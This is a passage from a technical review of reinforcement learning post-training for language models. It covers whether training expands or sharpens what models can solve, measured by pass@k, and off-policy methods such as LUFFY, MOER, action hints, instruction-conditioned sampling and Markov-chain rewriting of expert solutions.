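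A second version learned to identify a person or thing from several clues, a task where each answer is either right or wrong. Of the prompts that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts. These prompts were not in the training data, because Databricks had removed every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong. No prompt went from always solved to never solved.

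Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not solve a prompt. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and would then have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16. Some of the 37.2% could therefore come from sampling again rather than from training. The result in *KARL* does not contradict the maths studies, because many of their curves had not crossed by k = 16 either.

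### When researchers control the pre-training

Nobody knows exactly what is in a public model's pre-training data, so a solution that looks new may come from a rare example in that data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings with single symbols, or the reverse. If one rule turns ae into c and another turns bc into a, the model can reduce bae to bc and then to a. The pre-training data consisted of long chains of such single steps.

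In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol in at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution made of single steps fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at difficulty 3 it is two steps too long, and so on. Harder problems therefore need shortcuts, such as going directly from bae to a. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, but not on whether each step followed the rules.

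The pretrained model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level. It solved 10 problems at difficulty 1, 3 at difficulty 2, 1 at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on difficulties 1 to 3, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

Because every rule is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify each step. At first the model got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most were shortcuts that the model had already used at earlier checkpoints. The model had rewards to learn from because it could already solve some of the easier problems, and the shortcuts it learned on those made harder problems solvable. The theorems about the base-model barrier do not cover this route.

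When trained only on its own correct answers, the learner improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the correct answers and 9 of the 12 wrong ones. Training on correct answers alone reinforces the step, because it copies those 2 answers in full. GRPO's average effect on the step is proportional to the step's frequency in correct answers minus its frequency in wrong ones, 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely.

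Whether the model learned shortcuts also depended on its pre-training data. It did not learn them reliably when reductions rarely followed one another in that data. Raising the total number of reductions without putting them in sequence did not help.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B and logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. The gates had made-up names so that the model could not rely on its knowledge of logic. After GRPO training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four levels within 16 attempts, although removing one gate at a time could not solve these circuits within the token limit. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 test circuits, the GRPO-trained model also correctly applied one shortcut that no training problem had required.

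### The order of training stages

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether sharpening depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including a lot of maths, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then post-trained these checkpoints in several ways, including GRPO alone and the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

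In the usual order, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32, whereas applying it directly to the same checkpoint raised both. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct GRPO increased pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. However, some runs on the earliest checkpoints did not improve, and the reported figures exclude them.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, causes the sharpening. Another, simpler reading of their results is that GRPO had less left to gain after supervised fine-tuning, which had already raised pass@32. With 10 billion or more tokens of pre-training, direct GRPO ended at about the same pass@32 as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The same final model can therefore appear to show expansion or sharpening, depending on which earlier model it is compared with.

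The experiment stopped at k = 32, where the starting models in Yue and colleagues' tests had often not yet caught up with the trained ones. Direct GRPO also worked less well on MATH, whose problems are harder. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pre-training increased the gain from GRPO on MATH much more than making the model four times as large did. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave a higher pass@32 than direct GRPO when its data contained about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, since these varied outside solutions provided coverage that the model's own samples did not.

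### Predicting the outcome from the starting model

These results suggest measuring the starting model before training it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take.

If the starting model can do the individual steps and often combines them into complete solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make those solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions appear in the samples. If it can't do the steps, it probably needs other training first.

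Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations. Qu fine-tuned small models on different examples, then trained all of them with the same GRPO procedure. The table gives results on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each.

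| Model and earlier training | Accuracy on F and G alone | pass@1, before and after GRPO | pass@64, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G | 100%, 100% | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F, G and 100 combinations | 100%, 100% | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F, G and 300 combinations | 100%, 100% | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
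| Qwen3-1.7B, F and 300 combinations | 97%, 0% | 0.3%, 17.2% | 3.3%, 37.6% |

Qwen could do both operations but never produced a rewarded combination of them to learn from. After it was given 100 examples of combinations, it did produce rewarded ones, and GRPO then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already high before GRPO, and most of the gain was in pass@1. Researchers call the first pattern expansion and the second sharpening. Both appeared here in the same model on the same task, depending on its starting point.

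Gemma may not be an exception, even though it also began with no successes on the test problems. Before GRPO, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, according to the training logs. If it solved each of those 6 only once, it was right about once in 21,000 answers. At that rate, there would be about a 64% chance that all 9,600 answers on the test problems were wrong.

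The last row is a problem for the second measurement, because the model scored zero on G alone but still used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that accuracy on single steps has not yet been shown to improve predictions based on the rate of complete solutions.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the model guessed it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a problem with 64% probability in 1,024 attempts and almost certainly in 8,192. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Training also made the final answers less varied, so some of the drop may reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than a lost ability to solve the problems.

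Guessing can't explain all of the starting model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. A program is also hard to get right by chance, because it has to pass a set of tests. On Wu and colleagues' three coding benchmarks, the first ProRL model gained 16 problems and lost 37.

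Failure in k attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below about 0.3%, and could be practically zero. This limit is still informative for the artificial language, because a problem with a success rate of 0.3% would have a pass@16 of about 5%. Solving it reliably in 16 attempts after training would be a large change, but wouldn't show that the starting model had no chance of sampling the solution.

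The number of attempts should also reflect the purpose of the comparison. A lower pass@256 matters to a user who can check answers automatically and make hundreds of attempts, but hardly matters to someone who needs one reliable answer. For explaining how the model learned, a more useful number is how many answers training sampled per problem. If a run sampled 160 answers to a problem and the starting model would have needed a million to find a correct one, the solution probably became more likely through learning on other problems or through gradual improvement during the run.

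### Disagreements about facts and about words

More measurements could settle the factual part of the dispute. Researchers could draw a second set of answers from the same starting model to see how many gains and losses come from chance. They could check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and measure the starting and trained models up to the same large k. Existing evidence already shows that training does not always reduce coverage, since several of Yue and colleagues' runs kept or slightly increased it. The results on the artificial language show that training is also not limited to solutions that the starting model produces within a thousand attempts.

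How often each outcome occurs in large runs remains uncertain. Most of the models tested have fewer than 35 billion parameters, and many of the runs were short or used a narrow set of problems. Current frontier models receive far more reinforcement learning and solve much harder problems, so the 2025 results from small models don't set a ceiling on what such training can achieve. But observing a frontier model's abilities isn't enough to determine which stage of training produced them.

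The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a new answer. If a new answer is one to which the starting model gives zero probability, training adds almost none, because the model gives almost every answer some probability. If it is one outside the effective support, meaning too unlikely to appear in a given number of attempts, the result depends on how many attempts are allowed. The definition also matters when training combines familiar steps. Before reinforcement learning, Abdulsalam and colleagues' model could already do each individual step but could not combine them into solutions short enough for the hardest problems. Readers who agree on what happened in the experiment can still disagree about whether the resulting shortcuts are a new ability or a rearrangement of old knowledge.

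## Experiments that add outside samples, hints or instructions

GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, and the learner may not produce a correct answer by chance before the run ends. Several research groups therefore deliberately make training more off-policy by drawing some answers from a source that succeeds more often, such as a stronger model or the same model with a hint in its prompt.

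### A stronger model's solution in every group

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, which puts one solution from DeepSeek-R1 into each group alongside seven from the learner. They kept only R1 solutions with a correct final answer, so the added solution always earns a reward of 1. Unlike GRPO, LUFFY does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

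If all seven of the learner's answers are wrong, the mean is 1/8, so R1's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the learner's answers gets −0.125. The advantage of R1's solution falls to 0.375 if the learner gets four answers right, and to zero if it gets all seven right. R1's solution therefore has the most influence on problems the learner can't yet solve.

The importance weights for R1's solution depend on R1's probability for each token. Computing these probabilities would mean running a very large model again, and R1 splits text into different tokens than the learner does. Yan and colleagues therefore set R1's probability to 1 everywhere, which makes the weight equal to the learner's own probability. The error is small for a token to which R1 gave a probability of 95%. But if both models gave a token a probability of 5%, the true weight is 1 and LUFFY starts from 0.05.

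Setting the probability to 1 assumes an expert that always writes exactly this solution. Such an expert never produces the learner's other answers, so the weights can't recover the on-policy gradient. Yan and colleagues prove that training with bounded weights approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but the policy at that point may not have the highest reward.

With these weights alone, the update hardly affects tokens that have low probability under the learner, although the learner may have the most to learn from them. The update mainly reinforces tokens that already have high probability under both models, and the learner's entropy collapsed much faster than in on-policy training. LUFFY therefore replaces the weight w with w/(w + 0.1). The table shows the resulting factor on the gradient of the token's log-probability, excluding the advantage.

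| Learner's probability of R1's token | Supervised fine-tuning | R1's probability set to 1 | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and compared several ways of using R1's solutions. The scores are average accuracy in percent.

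| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding R1's solution without reshaping the weights gave an average of 44.4% on maths, slightly below on-policy training. Reshaping raised the average to 47.8%, and removing the clipping from the learner's own answers raised it to 50.1%. Neither change helped when the group contained only the learner's answers.

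A model trained with LUFFY still imitates R1 heavily. Its similarity to R1's text was 44.8 on BLEU, which measures shared phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 57.5 after fine-tuning and 8.8 after on-policy training. Its answers were about 2,800 tokens long, compared with about 4,600 for the fine-tuned model, which often copied R1's long, searching style on problems it then got wrong.

LUFFY's clearest advantage over on-policy training came with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a harder set of problems, the reward in on-policy training fell to zero, while LUFFY's kept rising. When trained on easier problems, where both methods worked, the model averaged 13.2% on the maths benchmarks with LUFFY and 9.6% with on-policy training. Both scores were below the 17.1% of Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

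### Starting from part of a solution

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner the beginning of R1's reasoning, and the learner writes the rest. For the first 50 updates, the learner gets all of the reasoning and writes only the final solution. The share of reasoning it gets then falls gradually to 10%. If the completed answer is wrong, MOER replaces it with R1's whole solution, so every guided answer in the group is correct.

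Zhong and colleagues treat the completion as off-policy even though the learner wrote it. Suppose the learner would write R1's opening only once in 10,000 answers, but finishes correctly half the time when given it. On its own, it would succeed this way once in 20,000 answers. Token weights don't include the opening's low probability, so they don't reflect this difference. Discarding failures adds a second bias, because the remaining completions succeed more often than the learner's usual ones.

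MOER therefore trains on the opening and the completion with supervised fine-tuning, but with lower token weights. Tokens with a probability above 0.1 get one-fifth of the usual weight, and less likely tokens get proportionally less. MOER still uses GRPO's clipped loss for the learner's own answers.

On the same model and data, MOER averaged 49.1% on maths and 59.0% on the other benchmarks. When Zhong and colleagues reran LUFFY, it scored 48.4% and 57.3%. This reduced LUFFY's maths lead over fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from 1.9 points to 0.2, but its lead on the other benchmarks remained large. Differences of less than a point mean little here because several of the maths tests are small.

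Replacing failed completions mattered more than how the loss treated successful ones. Without replacement, MOER averaged 46.2% on maths and eventually collapsed. With replacement, treating the completions as on-policy gave 48.9%, almost the same as the full method, although the answers became much longer late in training. TRAPO, an earlier method that also uses openings and in which up to half of each group could contain expert text, collapsed in the rerun.

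Zhong and colleagues also found that LUFFY collapsed when they made four updates per batch, which they attribute to the lack of clipping. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with LUFFY did well on maths but scored 2.7% and 1.0% on two multiple-choice science tests. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the checker could read. With MOER, the scores were 89.1% and 43.4%.

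On AIME 2025, both methods solved about two-thirds of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the starting model or the one trained with GRPO. This fits the view that outside solutions can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the test has only 30 problems.

### Hints that disappear after sampling

A hint in the prompt changes the sampler without changing the model's parameters. Suppose an agent makes a useful web search 60% of the time when its prompt recommends the search, and 3% of the time otherwise. The sampler is the model with the hint, and the learner is the model without it, because users won't supply one. The importance weight of that search is 0.03/0.60 = 0.05. The same model computes both probabilities, so both are known.

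*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to train search agents. The hints are lists of actions that lead to the answer, without the reasoning behind them. Such actions are easier to collect than complete expert solutions because records of people using computers contain many of them. The agent first attempts each task several times without help. It receives the first few actions only if all of these attempts fail, and the software searches for the shortest list that produces a success.

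The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three search benchmarks and one instruction-following test. A larger search agent supplied the answers for fine-tuning.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 81.3 |
| Action guidance | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 35.0 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 77.8 |
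| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then action guidance | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 77.4 |

Guidance roughly matched or beat the usual two-stage training on these search tasks and did not weaken instruction following. But on a fourth search benchmark, in Chinese, the fine-tuned models led by about five points or more. Guidance's gains over on-policy training were smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 4 to 11 points. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to build the best possible fine-tuning baseline.

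An agent trained with hints can learn to use them without learning to solve tasks unaided. Removing the step that trains the unguided model on guided answers lowered the score on WebWalkerQA from 39.9% to 21.8% and the score on GAIA to 22.3%, below ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is less clear when a learner should get help. Guiding the agent on every task, including ones it had already solved, lowered its GAIA score to 24.3%. But in Zhong and colleagues' maths runs, a version that always included R1's full solution averaged 48.6%, while one that replaced a wrong answer with that solution averaged 47.1%. The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of help, so their results don't give a general rule.

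### General instructions

Hints of this kind need a known route to the answer. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) instead uses the same five instructions for every maths problem. One is to look for a symmetry that would simplify the problem. In each group of eight answers, the model generates five with one instruction each and three with none.

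Suppose a solution has a 0.1% chance of appearing normally and a 20% chance with one of the instructions. A group then contains it about 21% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight plain samples. The other four instructions may be useless for that problem, which wastes some samples but does no lasting harm if training can ignore the failures.

DAPO trains the model on the answers with their instructions still in the prompt. A forward KL term then trains the model to reproduce the correct answers without the instructions. Leaving out wrong answers seems to matter, because in a single run that copied them too, accuracy ended 12.9% below plain DAPO in relative terms.

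With Qwen3-1.7B and five runs per method, DAPO averaged 24.4% accuracy on five maths benchmarks and the full method averaged 25.6%. Instructions without the KL term gave 24.8%, which is within the noise. With Qwen3-4B and three runs per method, DAPO scored 36.1% and the full method scored 34.5%.

Dilkes and colleagues link this difference to coverage. Before training, the instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% but lowered the larger model's from 63.3% to 55.8%. A developer could run this comparison with little compute before deciding whether to train. The coverage explanation is uncertain because more than a fifth of the larger model's answers before training ran past the length limit.

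The wider coverage also did not carry over to the trained model when the instructions were removed. Without them, the trained 1.7B model had a pass@256 of 47.5%, slightly below DAPO's 48.3%, and adding them back raised it to 50.8%. Training made some good answers more frequent, but much of the variety still depended on the prompt.

### Rewriting outside solutions before training

Another option is to make the outside data more like the learner's own outputs and then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) aim for the learner's own distribution restricted to correct answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues also favour on theoretical grounds. Sampling from the learner and keeping only the correct answers would produce this distribution, but it takes too many attempts on hard problems.

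They start from an expert solution and change it gradually with a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each draft depends only on the one before. The method builds an answer in blocks:

1. The model sees the problem, the expert solution and the draft so far, and extends the draft by one block in its own words.
2. The software cuts the draft at a random point, and the model rewrites everything after the cut, still with the expert solution in view.
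3. The software compares how likely the old and new drafts are when the model sees only the problem, and decides which to keep.
4. After ten such rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

In the exact version, called Metropolis–Hastings, the new draft x′ replaces the old draft x with probability

min( 1, [p(x′) κ(x | x′)] / [p(x) κ(x′ | x)] )

Here p is the model without the expert solution, and κ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. The second ratio corrects for drafts that the rewriting step proposes unusually often. Over many steps, the drafts follow the target distribution, and the KL divergence from the learner never rises.

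To save computation, Karan and colleagues used a simpler rule that kept whichever draft had the higher probability under the model, which changes the target distribution. If one correct draft is three times as likely as another, the exact rule selects the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, while the simpler rule never switches from the first to the second. This moves the data towards the learner's most typical correct answers and gives less variety than the exact rule would. About 4–6% of the rewritten answers were wrong.

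| Training | Chemistry | Five older skills, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's solutions | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuning after one plain rewrite | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuning after the Markov chain | 66.0% | 58.6% |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models learned slightly more with self-distillation on medical questions, and on chemistry when the model was Olmo-3-7B, but the Markov chain method better preserved older skills.

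Qwen2.5-3B started at 31.5% on the harder levels of MATH and fell to 24.3% after fine-tuning on the original solutions. It reached 49.5% with the rewritten solutions, 45.7% with GRPO, and 54.5% with the rewritten solutions followed by GRPO. The GRPO model scored only 31.3% on MATH-500, which includes easier problems, so answer format may have affected its scores and the comparison with GRPO needs some caution.

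Developers do the rewriting only once, before training, but the number of tokens they must generate grows with the square of the answer's length. Solutions ten times as long would need about a hundred times as many tokens, which is a serious obstacle for long reasoning.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to sample more widely is to raise the learner's temperature. With two options at 10% and 90%, a temperature of 1.2 raises the less likely one to about 14%. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely on each of the many routine tokens a correct solution may need.

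Suppose a solution needs that 10% choice and 100 other tokens, each of which the model gets right 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the solution's probability is 3.7%. At 1.2, the probability of each routine token falls to 97.9%, and that of the whole solution falls to 1.6%. The higher temperature makes the text more varied but produces fewer examples of this solution. Dilkes and colleagues make a similar argument for using instructions, since random changes to tokens often produce incoherent text or the same idea in other words.

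Higher temperatures help some models. In Yan and colleagues' tests, pass@8 rose with temperature for models trained on-policy or with LUFFY, but fell for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues' agents also benefited from a higher temperature on hard prompts only.

If the learner's temperature stays at 1, the rare choice in the example has an importance weight of about 0.72, and the whole solution has a weight of 2.3. Fakoor and colleagues' failed run lacked this correction because its recorded probabilities left out the temperature.

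### How far away the sampler should be

A sampler close to the learner is often enough when the learner already has the desired behaviour. To shorten the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers that were both correct and short. Its average answer shrank from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.0% to 59.9%. The share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.6%, so the model did not learn to solve more problems.

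An identity in Karan and colleagues' proof helps to separate useful distance from the rest. Let q be any distribution over correct answers to a problem, p the learner, p_C the learner restricted to correct answers, and Z its success rate. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log Z

If the learner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, −log Z is 6.9. Suppose a stronger model's solutions have a divergence of 150. Being correct accounts for 6.9 of this, and the other 143 comes from differences in wording and method. Rewriting the solutions can reduce the 143 but not the 6.9. If the learner already succeeds half the time, −log Z is only 0.7, so it can learn little more about that problem from its own correct answers.

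Two tests by Karan and colleagues support reducing the avoidable part of the divergence. In the first, they increased the number of rewrites from zero to ten. The data's divergence from Qwen fell, and chemistry accuracy tended to rise. In the second, they trained Qwen on solutions rewritten for Olmo, which were about as accurate as those rewritten for Qwen. Qwen scored 57.3%, compared with 66.0% when trained on the solutions rewritten for Qwen and 61.8% when trained on GPT-5's original solutions. Few experiments isolate closeness to the learner this well, but both tests cover a single chemistry task.

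The avoidable part is sometimes useful, because a developer may want to teach a new method or, as in Kutasov and colleagues' safety training, a different way of reasoning. Ji and colleagues' agents benefited mainly from getting past the point where every attempt failed. Longer lists of actions increased the variance of the log importance weights, even when a shorter list already produced a success. Without the search for the shortest sufficient list, GAIA accuracy fell from 35.9% to 27.2%.
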